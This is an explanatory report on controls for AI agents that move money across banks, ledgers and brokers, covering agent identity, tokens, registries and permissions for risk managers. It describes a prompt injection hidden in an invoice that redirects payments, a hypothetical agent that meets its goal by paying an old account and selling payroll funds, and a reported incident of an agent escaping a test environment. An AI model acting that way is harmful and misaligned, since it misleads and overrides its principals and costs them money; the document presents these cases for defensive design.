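# Controls for AI agents that act across connected financial systems

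## What changes when an AI system acts repeatedly across linked financial systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps with software tools. In finance, the tools are connections to banks, accounting ledgers, currency brokers and card networks, and the steps include moving money. The agent acts for a person or firm, called its principal. The principal uses controls to keep the agent within intended bounds, notice when it strays and repair the damage. Many of these controls are older than AI. Banks have long capped payments, and bookkeepers have long compared the ledger with the bank statement. An agent puts new strain on these controls because it acts hundreds of times a day, across several separately run systems, through a series of steps that nobody specified in advance.

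### One invoice from email to settlement

A British company's treasury department, which manages its cash, might use an agent to read invoices, update the ledger, move cash between two banks, convert currency through a broker and pay suppliers. In this example, the agent carries out about 500 actions a day, and its average payment is £2,000. An action is an instruction that changes something in one of the systems, so reading a document does not count.

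On a Monday morning, a German supplier emails an invoice for €2,300, or £2,000 at €1.15 to the pound. The agent opens the email in the company's mailbox and extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the account number. It finds the matching order in the ledger and records a debt of €2,300. The company keeps most of its sterling at Bank A but pays suppliers from Bank B, so the agent transfers £2,000 from A to B. It then instructs the broker to exchange the £2,000, and the broker delivers €2,300 to the company's euro account at Bank B. The agent pays the supplier from that account. Once Bank B reports that the payment has settled, the agent marks the invoice as paid in the ledger.

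The agent took five actions in four systems and only read a mailbox. These systems are linked in the sense that one agent can act in all of them, though different organisations or departments run them. Bank A's records show a transfer between two accounts of the same company, the broker's show a small currency trade, and Bank B's show a payment to a German firm. Each entry is unremarkable by itself. Only the ledger connects the payment to an invoice, and the agent wrote that ledger entry.

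If the agent handled only invoices like this one, it would pay a hundred of them a day, £200,000 in all. If every action were a payment, it would pay out £1 million a day.

### Agents, scripts and advisers

Two older kinds of software do parts of an agent's job. A script follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, such as paying an invoice on its due date if it matches the order and queuing it otherwise. A recommending model reads the invoice and suggests an action for a clerk to carry out. Suppose the German supplier's covering email offers to take half the money now and half in March. The script has no branch for this, so it either queues the invoice or pays the full sum. The recommending model proposes two payments and waits for the clerk. The agent may split the debt in the ledger, buy half the euros today and schedule a second purchase for March, although nobody specified those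 steps.

Labels are a poor guide to which kind of software a firm has. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) observes that the word "agentic" now covers older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. He reserves it for systems that decide how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a human. By that definition, a script that calls a language model to read the invoice and then follows fixed steps is not an agent, though it can misread the amount just as badly as an agent can.

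A system is harder to classify when a person approves its recommendations with little review. A clerk who approves 500 recommendations a day at a glance has in practice left the decisions to the model. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The June draft of its guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists the assumption that human involvement makes oversight effective as one of the misconceptions that weaken oversight.

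### How much the human still decides

Because the line between advising and acting blurs like this, it helps to ask what is left for the human to do. Mills sorts the possibilities into five roles, with reference to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. In the treasury department they would look like this:

- **Operator.** The human does the work and uses AI as a tool. A clerk asks a model to summarise an invoice.
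- **Collaborator.** Human and AI plan and act together. The clerk and the model work out the week's cash needs, and the clerk corrects the plan as it takes shape.
- **Consultant.** The AI leads and the human gives guidance. The system draws up the week's payments and asks which suppliers should come first.
- **Approver.** The AI prepares or starts actions and the human authorises the key steps. The agent queues a payment and the treasurer releases it.
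- **Observer.** The AI acts continuously within limits that the human set in advance, and the human monitors the results.

The names describe the person's role, so the "consultant" is the human whom the AI consults. This is easy to misread as the reverse, and Mills himself is slightly inconsistent about it. In one passage the AI at this level recommends and the human decides, while in another the AI carries out tasks and seeks guidance when it needs to.

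The treasury agent's position on the scale depends on the payment. If the treasurer signs off the first payment to any new supplier and otherwise reads a report at the end of the day, she is an approver for those first payments and an observer for everything else, including the German invoice. Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous, and he expects firms to give agents more freedom where a task is routine and easy to reverse. He thinks the most serious difficulties over consent, accountability and redress arise at the observer's end of the scale, where the human no longer makes each decision. For the treasurer, part of the difficulty is that the day's payments have already gone out when she opens her report.

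### Repetition

The chance that something goes wrong on a given day depends on how often the agent acts as well as how well it acts. If p is the chance that a single action is wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the treasury agent gets one action in a thousand wrong, the chance of at least one error in a day of 500 actions is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Over a five-day week, it is about 92%. Over 20 working days, the agent takes 10,000 actions and makes 10 errors on average.

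A clerk with the same error rate would have only a 5% chance of making a mistake on any given day, because the clerk would take just 50 actions. The agent's error rate would have to fall to about one in 50,000 actions to reduce its daily chance of an error to 1%.

The 0.1% error rate is an assumption, and it may be too low for reading documents. The FSB's draft describes a commercial bank whose AI assistant for small-business lending extracted financial data with "over 80% accuracy" and left the credit decision to human approvers. Loan files are messier than invoices, and a firm would presumably not let a system with that accuracy make payments on its own. But even at a 1% error rate, the treasury agent would have a 99% chance of taking at least one wrong action each day.

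The assumption that errors are independent is the weaker one, because an agent that misreads one invoice from a supplier will probably misread later invoices in the same layout. Errors therefore cluster. An average error rate of 0.1% could mean one error every second day, or 199 days without errors followed by a day with 100. In the second pattern, the chance of an error on any given day is only 0.5%, far lower than 39%, but if the 100 wrong actions are payments of average size, the agent makes £200,000 of wrong payments in one day. A firm that tests its agent for a month would most likely see no errors.

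The treasurer cannot solve this by checking every action by hand, because at two minutes each, one day's actions would take almost 17 hours to review. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) interprets the FSB's draft as acknowledging that human review has limits at scale, which shaped the board's advice on oversight.

### Linkage

A mistake in a single system stays there until somebody uses the record, but an agent working across linked systems carries it from one to the next. Suppose the agent misses a decimal point and records the German debt as €23,000. It moves £20,000 from Bank A to cover the recorded debt, the broker exchanges it, and Bank B pays out €23,000. At each step the instruction comes from an authorised customer with enough money in the account. Neither the banks nor the broker have the invoice, so they have nothing to compare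 the amount with. Checking the payment against the ledger later wouldn't reveal the error either, because both show €23,000.

Repairing the error also takes longer than making it. Correcting the ledger takes a minute, but the supplier has the surplus €20,700, and the payment may have reached finality, the point after which the sender can no longer revoke it. If the supplier sends the money back, the company must convert it again at the new rate. A 1% fall in the euro would cost about £180, before the broker's charges. This is manageable for one invoice, but repairing the clump of 100 would be a project for several people at four organisations.

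Financial systems are also linked across firms. Mills worries that if many firms rely on the same few models, a change or failure in one model could cause the same mistake in many places at once. The treasury agent's supplier may well run an agent too, built on the same model and prone to misreading the same layout. If both agents make the same error, the two parties are less likely to catch it by checking each other's figures.

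### The agent's own choice of steps

A reviewer can read a script before it runs and list every path through it, but cannot do this for an agent, because the agent works out its steps anew each time. The treasurer gives it a goal, such as paying every supplier on time while leaving as little cash idle as possible. The agent may find a good method that nobody had thought of, but it may also cover a Friday afternoon shortfall at Bank B by selling the euros that the company had set aside for Monday's payroll in Germany. The agent takes each of these steps legitimately on other days.

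An AI agent's past good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will act in future than a script's would be. Mills notes that models may answer similar questions differently when the wording, context or settings vary, and that a model tested at deployment can perform differently as the conditions around it change. The FSB also warns, in the final version of its guidance as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that agents' behaviour and capabilities may change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A treasury department that connects its agent to a second broker would therefore need to test it again as if it were new.

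AI systems are also running for longer between human checks. Mills cites research by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which found that the length of task a leading system can complete unaided had doubled roughly every seven months, and faster recently. That finding covers software tasks that the systems completed about half the time. A treasurer would want a much higher success rate before letting a system run unchecked.

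### Four causes of one wrong payment

Suppose €2,300 leaves Bank B for an account that does not belong to the supplier. Bank B's record may look the same in each of the following cases.

The agent may have made an honest error. Two suppliers have nearly identical names, and it took the account number from the wrong record.

The agent may have read everything correctly but pursued its goal wrongly. Its instructions were to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. When the supplier's new account failed a name check at the bank, the agent sent the money to an old account number that was still on file. This cleared the invoice only in the sense that the ledger no longer showed it as overdue.

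A third possibility is that a fraudster added a line to an invoice telling the agent to update the supplier's bank details, and the agent treated it as an instruction. This kind of manipulation is called prompt injection.

Alternatively, the agent may have done nothing. A thief may have obtained its credential, the secret or signed token that proves its identity to Bank B, and sent the payment directly.

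The first two causes can be hard to tell apart. The FSB's draft mentions agents that misunderstand unclear instructions and carry out the wrong task. If a careful reader would have understood the instruction, the failure looks like an error. If the instruction left out something the principal cared about, the goal itself was faulty, and a more capable agent might pursue it further. Causes can also combine, as when a fraudster's text leads an agent to disclose its credential.

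The difference matters because the causes have few remedies in common. A new credential locks out the thief but does not stop an agent from misreading. A better model may make fewer errors and still follow a badly written goal. When the treasurer discovers the payment, she does not know which cause is responsible, and the agent is already working on the next payment.

### What the six controls do

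Since no remedy covers all four causes, a firm needs several controls that fail for different reasons:

- **Verifiable identity** lets a bank or broker establish which agent sent an instruction and for which principal.
- **Bounded permissions** fix which kinds of action the agent may take on which accounts and records.
- **Operating limits enforced outside the model** cap the amount, speed, timing, recipients and order of permitted actions, in software that the agent cannot alter.
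- **Monitoring across systems** joins the records of the banks, the broker and the ledger to reveal harm that no single record shows.
- **Incident response** stops the agent and deals with the payments and trades it has already started.
- **Reversal** recovers the money or offsets the effect of what the agent did.

Identity checks, permissions and limits can all block a wrong payment before it is sent. But identity checks would not stop the agent that picked the wrong supplier record, because it was the right agent, acting for the right company.

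### How many firms use agents

Agents have spread through finance quickly, though the published figures measure different things. When the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the FCA, collected answers from 118 firms, surveys of this kind hardly covered agents. Mills reports that by mid-2026 more than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying them, and that most deployments were limited in scope and subject to human oversight. Because Mills's figure counts a pilot in one back office the same as a live system, it is an upper bound on the share of firms with agents in live use.

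Mills cites adoption figures for AI of every kind from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF). In that survey, 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached the more advanced stages. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises what appears to be the same survey and stresses the gap between firms running early experiments and those that have built AI into the whole institution.

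The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported a higher number. According to CIO Dive (2026), its June report found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, which works out to 58% of all firms. That is hard to reconcile with Mills's description of narrow, supervised deployments unless "autonomy" in the report means much less independence than the observer's end of his scale, which it probably does.

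The FSB's draft describes a large bank whose agent watches for new fraud patterns and writes rules to catch them. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the draft credits it with a part in cutting fraud losses by over 20% in half a year. A team of analysts approves every rule before it takes effect, which makes them approvers in Mills's sense. In trading, the FSB found little evidence that firms let generative AI act fully autonomously, though some were exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare orders. The treasury agent goes further than the agents in these examples because it sends money to outsiders without anyone approving each payment.

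### Who asks for controls, and with what force

The FSB makes the broadest request. It published its draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October. The draft sets out 12 practices for financial institutions. Four concern the whole organisation: board oversight, clear responsibilities, a risk management framework and continued staff learning. Six apply to each use of AI over its life: an assessment of how much depends on it, model choice, data, explainability, performance and human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. None is specifically about an agent's identity, payment limits or reversing transactions, so a firm could follow all 12 and still have to design most of the treasury agent's controls itself.

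The final version goes further on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped the draft's advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This change is sensible, because a manager who thinks of the agent as a junior colleague will expect it to hesitate before selling euros needed for payroll. As background, CNA cites a series of incidents that had alarmed policymakers, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

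FSB decisions are not legally binding, and when it released the draft practices, the FSB (2026) said it did not intend them as an international standard. However, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* (2026), the law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may in time use the practices to judge whether firms meet their existing duties, such as those on operational resilience.

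Britain is taking a similar course. Mills's recommendations, which include laying the foundations for "agentic finance", go to the FCA's board and executive, who decide what to do with them. He found the existing framework sound, and the firms that responded to him wanted to know how to apply it to AI rather than have it replaced. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its dealings with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems. These examples are not rules, and the binding duties remain in regimes that predate agents, such as the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm.

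Singapore separates guidance on agents from guidance for financial firms. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary framework on agentic AI for organisations in any sector. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, had consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for how financial institutions manage AI risk, including risk from agents. The Monetary Authority also contributed to the international text, since its deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, led the FSB's work on AI.

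Most of this does not apply to the company with the treasury agent, because it is a customer of financial institutions and not one itself. The FSB's practices and the FCA's examples concern its banks and its broker. Any requirements those firms set for software that signs in to a customer's account will probably appear in their contracts with the company.

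## Identity: showing which agent acted and for whom

Bank B can hold the treasury agent to the terms of its contract with the company only if it can tell that an agent has signed in, which agent it is, and whose money is involved. "Identity" usually refers to all three checks, but each can fail separately.

Authentication establishes that a party is who or what it claims to be. In practice, the party proves that it holds a secret, such as a cryptographic key, that nobody else should have. Authorisation determines whether that party may take a particular action. Accountability means being able to trace an action to the person or firm that must answer for it.

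A thief who has the agent's key passes Bank B's authentication and may stay within the agent's authorisation, but the bank's record then identifies the wrong party. A shop that accepts a gift card authorises a purchase without authenticating anyone. When a bank clerk uses her own login to pay a friend from a client's account, authentication and accountability both work, but she had no authority to make the payment.

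### Five identities behind one payment

Suppose that a software supplier hosts the treasury agent for the company, and that four copies of the agent share the day's 500 actions. The software supplier rents the language model from an AI developer. A full record of the German payment would then identify five things:

- The **principal** is the company. It is Bank B's customer, and the money is its own.
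- The **operating firm** is the software supplier, which Bank B would phone if the agent misbehaved.
- The **registered product** is the treasury agent as the software supplier sells it, under a fixed name. If another customer reports a fault in it, Bank B can look for payments by the same product.
- The **running instance** is the copy that sent the payment, say copy 3. Each copy has its own working memory and has read different emails.
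- The **model version** is the exact release of the language model that copy 3 was using at the time.

Recording which copy of an agent sent each payment helps the treasurer find the cause of a failure. Suppose a company runs four copies and five payments go to the wrong accounts. If the cause affected all four copies equally, the chance that one copy sent all five would be (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. So if copy 3 sent all five, the treasurer should check what copy 3 had read, and she can stop it while the other three keep running. This inference fails if the software always gives one vendor's invoices to the same copy, because a misread invoice layout would then look like a fault in that copy.

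### What a borrowed login destroys

The quickest way to connect an agent to a bank is to give it an employee's username and password. If the treasurer gives the agent hers, Bank B's log for the German invoice will read "treasurer, 10:14, €2,300", as if she had entered the payment herself.

If an agent uses a treasurer's password and a payment goes to the wrong account, the log is consistent with at least three explanations: the agent chose the account, the treasurer chose it, or someone else had the password. The treasurer cannot prove that she did not make the payment, and if she did make it, she can blame the agent.

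The problem is worse when a company requires one employee to create a large payment and another to release it. If the agent holds both employees' logins, the log shows two names on every such payment, and an auditor will conclude that two people reviewed it even though nobody did.

If the agent, a currency script and a reporting tool share an account called "treasury-system", the treasurer's name stays out of the log, but the log still doesn't show which program acted. Sharing the account also makes the company slow to change the password when it suspects a problem with the agent, because the change would stop all three programs.

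When an agent uses the login of the person it acts for, which is called impersonation, the bank sees only that person. In delegation, the bank sees both the person and the agent. Most tools for delegation existed before AI agents, and a firm can combine them.

### Short-lived credentials

A program that signs in with a password needs to keep the password somewhere it can read it, and a thief may be able to read it there too. Short-lived workload credentials remove the stored password. A workload is simply a running program, and an open standard called SPIFFE describes one way to give each workload its own identity. The sequence is roughly this:

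1. Copy 3 starts on the software supplier's servers and asks a credential service for an identity.
2. The service checks with the servers' own management software which program is asking and where it is running.
3. If the details match an approved entry, copy 3 receives a private key and a signed certificate, which links its name to the matching public key.
4. The certificate expires after, say, an hour. The service replaces it before then, as long as the program still matches the entry.

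A thief who copies the key can use it for an hour at most, unless he can also get its replacement. The agent normally takes about 60 actions an hour, so a key that lasted three months would cover more than 30,000 actions, assuming eight-hour working days. A thief would not keep to the agent's pace, so a short key life limits how long he has but not how much he can take in that time.

### A token that names two parties

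The certificate tells Bank B which program is asking, but not for whom. OAuth, the standard behind most buttons that let one app use an account held with another service, has an extension that supplies the missing half. It is called token exchange, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2020 as RFC 8693. A token here is a short signed statement that a program shows to get access. If Bank B runs the service that issues tokens, the exchange goes like this:

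1. The treasurer signs in to Bank B in the morning, and the bank issues a token that represents the company.
2. Copy 3 sends this token to the bank's token service, together with proof of its own identity, and asks for access to the payments system.
3. The token service checks both and confirms that the company has allowed this agent to act for it.
4. The service issues a new token, valid for five minutes, with the company as its subject and copy 3 as its actor.
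5. Copy 3 presents the new token with the payment instruction, and Bank B logs both names.

Under RFC 8693, the standard for token exchange, the agent's name goes in a token field called "act". The standard also permits impersonation, in which the service leaves this field out. A bank that advertises support for token exchange may therefore keep a log that never names the agent, so the company should ask to see a sample entry.

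Here are the fields of the token for the German payment, in plain words:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | Bank B's token service | Who signed the token |
| Subject (sub) | The company | For whom the agent acts |
| Actor (act) | Treasury agent, copy 3 | Who is acting |
| Client (client_id) | Bank B's registration number for the product | Which product this is |
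| Audience (aud) | Bank B's payments system | Where the token is valid |
| Scope (scope) | Create payments from the euro account | What the agent may do |
| Issued (iat) | Monday, 10:14 | When the token starts |
| Expires (exp) | Monday, 10:19 | When the token stops working |
| Token number (jti) | A number never used before | Telling this token from all others |
| Key (cnf) | Fingerprint of copy 3's public key | Making a stolen copy of the token useless |

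The token allows copy 3 of the treasury agent to create payments from the company's euro account, through Bank B's payments system, until 10:19 on Monday. It does not include the operating firm, but the bank can look that up in its file on the product. There is no standard field for the model version, so the company and the bank would have to agree to add one.

### Signed requests and portable credentials

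The token is valid for any payment from the euro account for five minutes, so it is weak evidence of what copy 3 asked for. A signed web request ties the agent's key to one instruction. Under RFC 9421, the standard for signing web requests since 2024, copy 3 computes a fingerprint of the message, which includes the amount and the account number. It then uses its private key to sign the fingerprint together with the web address and the time. Bank B recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature against the public key. If someone has changed €2,300 to €23,000 in transit, the fingerprints differ and the bank rejects the message.

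Bank B can store the signed instruction and produce it months later as evidence, because only a holder of copy 3's private key could have signed it. But the signature protects only the parts of the instruction it covers. If the programmer includes the web address but forgets the fingerprint of the message, a criminal could change the amount and the signature would still pass verification.

All this assumes that Bank B already knows the agent. A currency broker that has never dealt with the agent can rely on a verifiable credential, which is a statement about the agent signed by an issuer the broker trusts. The agent holds the credential and presents it when asked. For example, an accreditation body might sign a statement that the software supplier operates the treasury agent and carries insurance for it. The broker can check the signature without contacting the accreditation body, but it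 still needs a way to learn whether the body has withdrawn the statement before it expires.

With verifiable credentials, the broker must still decide which issuers to trust, and a dishonest software supplier could set up its own issuer. Someone eventually has to maintain a list of trusted issuers.

### Two identity systems that do not connect

Mills found that Britain has no definition of agent identity, no requirement to verify it, and no registry of firms that operate agents. A bank therefore can't distinguish an agent it doesn't know from an impostor. The company with the treasury agent can solve this by registering the agent with each bank in a contract. But if 1,000 operators had to do this with 200 financial firms, they could need up to 200,000 separate arrangements. With a common registry, 1,200 connections would be enough.

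Mills wants the human and the agent each to have an identity, with a chain of responsibility that runs from the human through the agent to the action and back. For the human identity, he points to Estonia, where 99% of citizens have a digital ID, and India, where 99.9% of adults have one. Those systems are useful because nearly everyone has them. He says whatever scheme Britain adopts should link to an identity for agents, but he does not propose a particular one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in its summary of the review, says agentic finance depends on foundations that do not yet fully exist.

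Payment companies and suppliers of enterprise identity software are building separate systems for identifying agents. The payment companies want merchants to know that a shopping agent is genuine and acts for a cardholder. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, for example, uses signed web requests to let merchants recognise approved agents. Enterprise identity software manages what employees and programs may access inside a firm, and its suppliers are extending their directories to agents, as Microsoft has done with Entra Agent ID. According to Mills, the two kinds of system do not work together, and neither do the products within each kind.

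The treasury agent could easily need two identity entries. The company's directory would list it as a program in the finance department, and a card network would list it as an approved buyer if the company let it pay for software subscriptions by card. The card network wouldn't know that both entries describe the same agent, so the company could delete the agent from its directory and leave the agent's card access working.

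Mills expects this split to cause several harms. Each platform's rules would determine who bears a loss and how a customer withdraws an agent's access. Meeting several sets of requirements would cost smaller firms disproportionately. A customer who wanted one agent to buy from several merchants with a single authorization might have to rely on workarounds with no legal standing. Regulators would see only what the platforms chose to disclose.

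His evidence for the split itself is thin, since he cites only a 2025 Mastercard article for it. New industries also often start with incompatible systems and settle on one later. Both families build their cryptography on open standards for tokens and signatures, which gives some reason for optimism that they will converge. It is harder to agree on who may register an agent, and who pays when it goes wrong, because money is at stake.

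### Work on common standards

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025) that existing standards can handle a simple agent working within one organisation's systems. It found them poorly suited to agents that cross between organisations, work for long periods without their users or pass tasks to other agents. The treasury agent is therefore a difficult case, since it crosses from the company to two banks and a broker on nearly every invoice. The foundation argued for delegation over impersonation and warned that separate proprietary identity systems would fragment the field.

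In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started with agents inside companies. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project to show how firms can apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. The centre invited comments until 2 April on questions including what information an agent's identity must contain and whether the identity should be permanent or change with each task. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched a broader initiative on agent standards in February.

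A concept paper is the first stage of such a project and contains no requirements that Bank B could copy into a contract. Because the project concerns enterprise systems, it would not solve the payment companies' half of the problem even if it fully succeeded.

In response to Mills, Britain's FCA plans to develop a framework for agentic finance with industry, other regulators and the leading AI developers. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) lists the framework's four subjects as agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

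### Registers inside a firm

A firm can list its own agents without waiting for a national scheme, and the FCA gives the example of firms that register their agents centrally. Many firms already have agents to register. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

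The treasury agent's entry in the register could list its purpose, its owner in the finance department, the systems it can reach, the model it runs on and the person who can switch it off. But somebody has to write the entry, and an analyst who connects his own agent to the ledger probably won't. The company can find such agents by comparing the register with the credentials its systems have issued and seeking an explanation for any credential without an entry. This comparison won't reveal the agent if the analyst lent it his own login.

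### When the customer brings the agent

So far, the company and its banks have known about the agent in advance. Identification is harder when a customer uses an agent that the financial firm has never seen. Chmiel (2026) counted at least ten brokers that had connected AI agents to live client accounts by July, in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. On 24 November, Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that Muse had been downloaded more than 10 million times since its American launch in September, and that Meta advertises it for tasks such as renewing car insurance and chasing refunds.

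The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) came out the same day, though it named no companies. According to The Paypers, the FCA asks regulated firms to work out four things about a customer who uses an agent:

- how the firm can establish that it is dealing with an agent
- what consents are in place
- what the agent may do
- how the customer can get help if something goes wrong

Suppose an insurer receives a request to renew a customer's car policy. If an agent sent the request and signed it, the insurer can recognise the agent. If the request is unsigned, the insurer cannot reliably tell whether it came from the customer or from an agent using the customer's browser and password. But the insurer can give honest agents a way to identify themselves and make it more convenient than using the browser.

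According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's guidance for consumers mentions two ways to consent, approving each transaction and giving advance permission within limits. An agent's assurance that the customer agreed is poor evidence of either, since a manipulated agent could give the same assurance. A token from a service where the customer signed in personally is much better evidence. It would also show what the agent may do, if its scope distinguishes renewing a policy from buying a more expensive one.

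If a customer needs help, Meta, the insurer and the bank that made the payment could each send them to one of the others unless it is clear which firm operates the agent. That firm may also need its own authorisation. The FCA says a business does not escape regulation by calling itself a technology provider, and Business Quarter notes that a product that only displays information may come within the rules once it gains new functions. An insurer that recorded an agent's name but not its version might not notice such a change.

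The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. A cautious insurer may well refuse. Mills anticipated this when he argued that a firm that cannot allocate liability for an outside agent's mistakes will ask the customer to confirm every step, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. The FCA's statement rests on existing, enforceable duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* lists fines, bans on individuals and prosecution among the FCA's powers over firms that break them.

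### An agent that starts other agents

The treasury agent may divide its work among helper agents, with one reading invoices, another comparing currency quotes and a third preparing payments. If the helpers use copy 3's certificate, Bank B's log will attribute everything to copy 3. As with a shared password, the log won't show which agent acted.

Under RFC 8693, the payment helper can exchange copy 3's token for a new one that names the helper as the actor, with copy 3 in a second "act" field nested inside the first. Bank B can then trace the chain from the helper to copy 3 and the company. However, the standard says the bank should base its decision on the company and the current actor alone and treat earlier actors as information. A bank that distrusts copy 3 would need another way to refuse its helpers. The list of actors also does not determine how much of copy 3's authority the helper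 should receive, which is a matter of permissions.

A single operator can also break the chain by omitting the agent's identity. If the currency helper uses an outside agent to find quotes, and that agent's operator issues tokens without an "act" field, everyone further along sees only the company. Scale is another problem, because three helpers for each of 500 actions would create 1,500 identities a day, most lasting less than a minute. A registry should therefore list products and operators, while each firm keeps its own log of instances.

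### A model that changes overnight

Suppose the AI developer replaces the model behind the treasury agent but keeps the model's name. The certificate, token and signatures still pass verification. The credential service checked the program on the software supplier's servers, but the model runs on the developer's servers, and the log records whatever version the developer reports.

If an agent's model is updated between Wednesday and Thursday, it is still the same agent for accountability, because the same company must answer for it. However, Wednesday's test results are out of date as evidence of how the agent will behave. The FCA's examples of good practice, as National Law Review summarises them, include managing suppliers so that a firm knows about model updates in advance and can plan for them. The FCA also found firms that relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them.

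The obvious remedy is a contract that fixes a dated model version and requires notice of changes. The treasurer can also run her own check, without anyone's cooperation, by giving the agent 200 old invoices with known answers every morning. If the new model makes an error on 1% of invoices, she has an 87% chance of seeing at least one error. But even the old model, with an error rate of 0.1%, would make at least one error on 18% of mornings, so she should investigate a single error before blaming the developer. Comparing each day's answers with the previous day's would also help, including correct answers whose form has changed.

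### A genuine agent that someone has manipulated

A fraudster hides a prompt injection in an invoice, which causes copy 3 to change a vendor's account number and send the payment to the new account. Every identity check still passes because copy 3 has a valid certificate and a correctly issued token from Bank B, and the signature matches.

Good identity records may even weaken the company's position in a dispute, since Bank B can produce a signed instruction from the company's own agent. They still help the investigation, because the treasurer can rule out an impostor who lacked the key and use the instance number to find the emails that copy 3 had read.

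### Objections to registries

A registry of agents could become a record of people's financial activity. If each bank or insurer contacted the registry whenever an agent appeared, the registry's operator would learn, for example, that a person's agent visited a debt adviser on Monday and a lender on Tuesday. Companies face a similar risk, because the pattern of enquiries could reveal to an insider which brokers a company uses and when it is short of cash.

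Much of this is avoidable. The registry can list operating firms and products and leave out customers and running instances. Banks can download the whole list each day, so that the registry's operator never learns which entry they needed. The company's name then appears only in the token that Bank B receives, and Bank B already knows its own customer. But this design gives up the monitoring across firms that Mills wants. To find patterns across firms, a regulator needs to connect one agent's actions at several institutions, and whatever lets the regulator do so would let an intruder do it as well. The regulator could leave these records with the firms and request them only during an investigation, which would protect privacy better but make the patterns slower to find.

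The other objection is that whoever runs the registry can decide who takes part in agentic finance. High fees or slow approval would favor large technology companies and shut out small software firms and hobbyists who write their own agents. Mills makes a similar complaint about proprietary identity systems, and a single official registry could create the same problem with a different gatekeeper.

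The meaning of an agent's registration would depend on the registry's entry requirements. Companies House, Britain's register of companies, admits almost any business that files the right documents, so an entry is no sign of quality. The Financial Conduct Authority's register of authorised firms is much harder to join, and an entry there means more. An agent registry on the Companies House model would confirm that an operator exists, controls a particular key and can be reached by phone. Each bank could then set its own conditions, and an unregistered agent could still act if the customer confirmed every payment.

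Fraudsters would register too, as they do at Companies House, so an entry would not be a reason to trust an agent with money. The open model still seems the better starting point, because when an unfamiliar agent appears, Bank B most needs the name of a firm that must answer for it. If the registry also judged whether agents were safe, its assessment of the treasury agent could be out of date as soon as the developer changed the model.

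## Permissions: what authority an agent receives and how it passes it on

Once Bank B has established that copy 3 of the treasury agent sent an instruction on the company's behalf, it must decide whether to carry the instruction out. It looks for a permission, a rule that defines which kinds of action an agent may take on which resources. An example is "the treasury agent may create payments from the euro account". Bank B's administrator can set up this rule without knowing why the company wants it.

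The company should set out its intentions in a mandate, a verifiable record of the authority a principal has given an agent, including its scope, limits and expiry. Bank B must be able to check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it since, usually using a digital signature. If the treasurer only emails a colleague that the agent "can handle the German invoices", Bank B cannot tell what she has authorised.

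Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. A programmer can list in advance the permissions a script needs, but can't do this for an agent that chooses its own steps.

A firm can instead start the agent with few permissions, log every refusal for a month and add the permissions that turn out to be missing. This is a sensible start, but if the agent pays VAT once a quarter, a month's log may not include it. The log also includes attempts that the agent should never have made. If the agent had lacked permission to sell euros on the Friday when it tried to use the payroll money, the log would have included a refusal, and a busy administrator might well have responded by granting the permission.

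### What the system allows and what the company authorised

Bank B may offer "create payments" only as a single permission that covers any payee in Europe, while the treasurer has authorised the agent to pay only 300 approved suppliers. If the agent pays another payee in Europe, Bank B's software accepts the payment because the agent's permission covers it, even though the agent has exceeded its authority.

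To fill this gap, the company could ask Bank B for a narrower permission, or route the agent's requests through a program of its own that holds the supplier list and rejects every other payee. A sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "pay only approved suppliers", is not a permission, because no system refuses the payment when the agent gets it wrong, even though the agent will probably follow the instruction nearly all the time.

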